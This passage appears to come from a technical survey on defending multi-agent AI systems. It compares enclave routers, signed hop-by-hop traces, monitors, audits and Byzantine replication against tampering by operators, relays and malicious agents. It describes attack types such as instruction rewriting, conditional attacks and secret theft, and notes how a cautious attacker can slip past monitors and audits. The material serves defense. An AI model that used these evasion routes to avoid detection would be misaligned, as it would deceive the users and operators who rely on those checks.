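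Four kinds of attack worked on an ordinary router but failed on AEGIS: rewriting an instruction, swapping a software package, attacking only under certain conditions, and stealing secrets. AEGIS added about six milliseconds to a small request. Its protection depends on sound hardware, an honest model company and careful inspection of the code. The trusted part of the code is only 851 lines long, and in a test with ten planted faults, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten. The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, which may be enough to reconstruct some of the text.

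SAGA's Provider would be harder to run in an enclave than AEGIS, which stores nothing between requests, because the Provider has to store every policy and revocation. The machine's owner could restart the enclave with an old copy of the database in which Notes is still active, so the design would need a way to detect outdated records.

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou et al., 2026) covers tasks that pass through a series of agents with different owners. Each agent signs a message stating what it did, what remains to be done and who should do it, and includes a hash of the previous message. Together these messages form a trace that nobody can alter or reorder without invalidating a signature or hash. A trusted auditor checks the trace, and then a language model looks for agents that followed the protocol but acted maliciously,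 for instance by giving a false answer.

Across 13 kinds of attack, the auditor's list of suspects included the guilty agent 98% of the time. Its precision was lower, at 83%, because some violations pointed equally to two agents. In the language-model step, the researchers told the model that an attack had taken place and asked it to name the culprit, so the results don't show how often it would accuse an agent after an honest run.

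The protocol is designed to handle malicious agents and assumes that messages between honest agents arrive unchanged. A corrupt relay would violate that assumption. The receiving agent would still notice the broken signature and reject the message, but the auditor would blame the innocent sender and receiver. To use these traces against relays, the auditor would have to treat the relay as a third suspect.

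### Choosing a combination

Whether prevention is worth its price depends mostly on how much harm the attacker can do before the repair. Let p be the chance of a compromise in a given year, N the number of requests corrupted before the repair, and h the harm from each. Prevention then saves at most

$$p\times N\times h$$

per year. Suppose p is 5% and a monitor limits a cautious attacker to four requests. If each one spoils a meeting at a cost of $100, prevention saves $20 a year. If each one sends a payment of $500,000 to the wrong account, it saves $100,000. Attackers choose their targets, so h should reflect the worst that a request could do rather than the average.

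For most agents behind a Provider like SAGA's, a monitor with light auditing is the best choice if the operator is willing and the users trust it. A few audits an hour can test the parts of the system the monitor doesn't cover. Together, the two methods would probably use less than a tenth of the Provider's capacity.

Users who don't trust the operator have to rely on audits. They should keep agents that can do serious damage off the system, because an audit is unlikely to catch an attacker who corrupts one well-chosen request.

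Byzantine replication makes sense for a small group of agents whose mistakes nobody can reverse, such as those that move money or release medical records. The other agents can stay on monitored shards. The operator should run the replicas on separately managed machines and avoid updating them all at once.

For a router between an agent and a model, signed responses are the simplest protection against tampering if the model company will provide them. If it won't, or if the messages are secret, an enclave is better, provided the router's operator will install one. Owners who control the agents at both ends can use several independent routes, and signed traces suit tasks that pass between agents with different owners. A user who can get none of these can still send planted requests, but connecting directly to the model company is safer for sensitive work.
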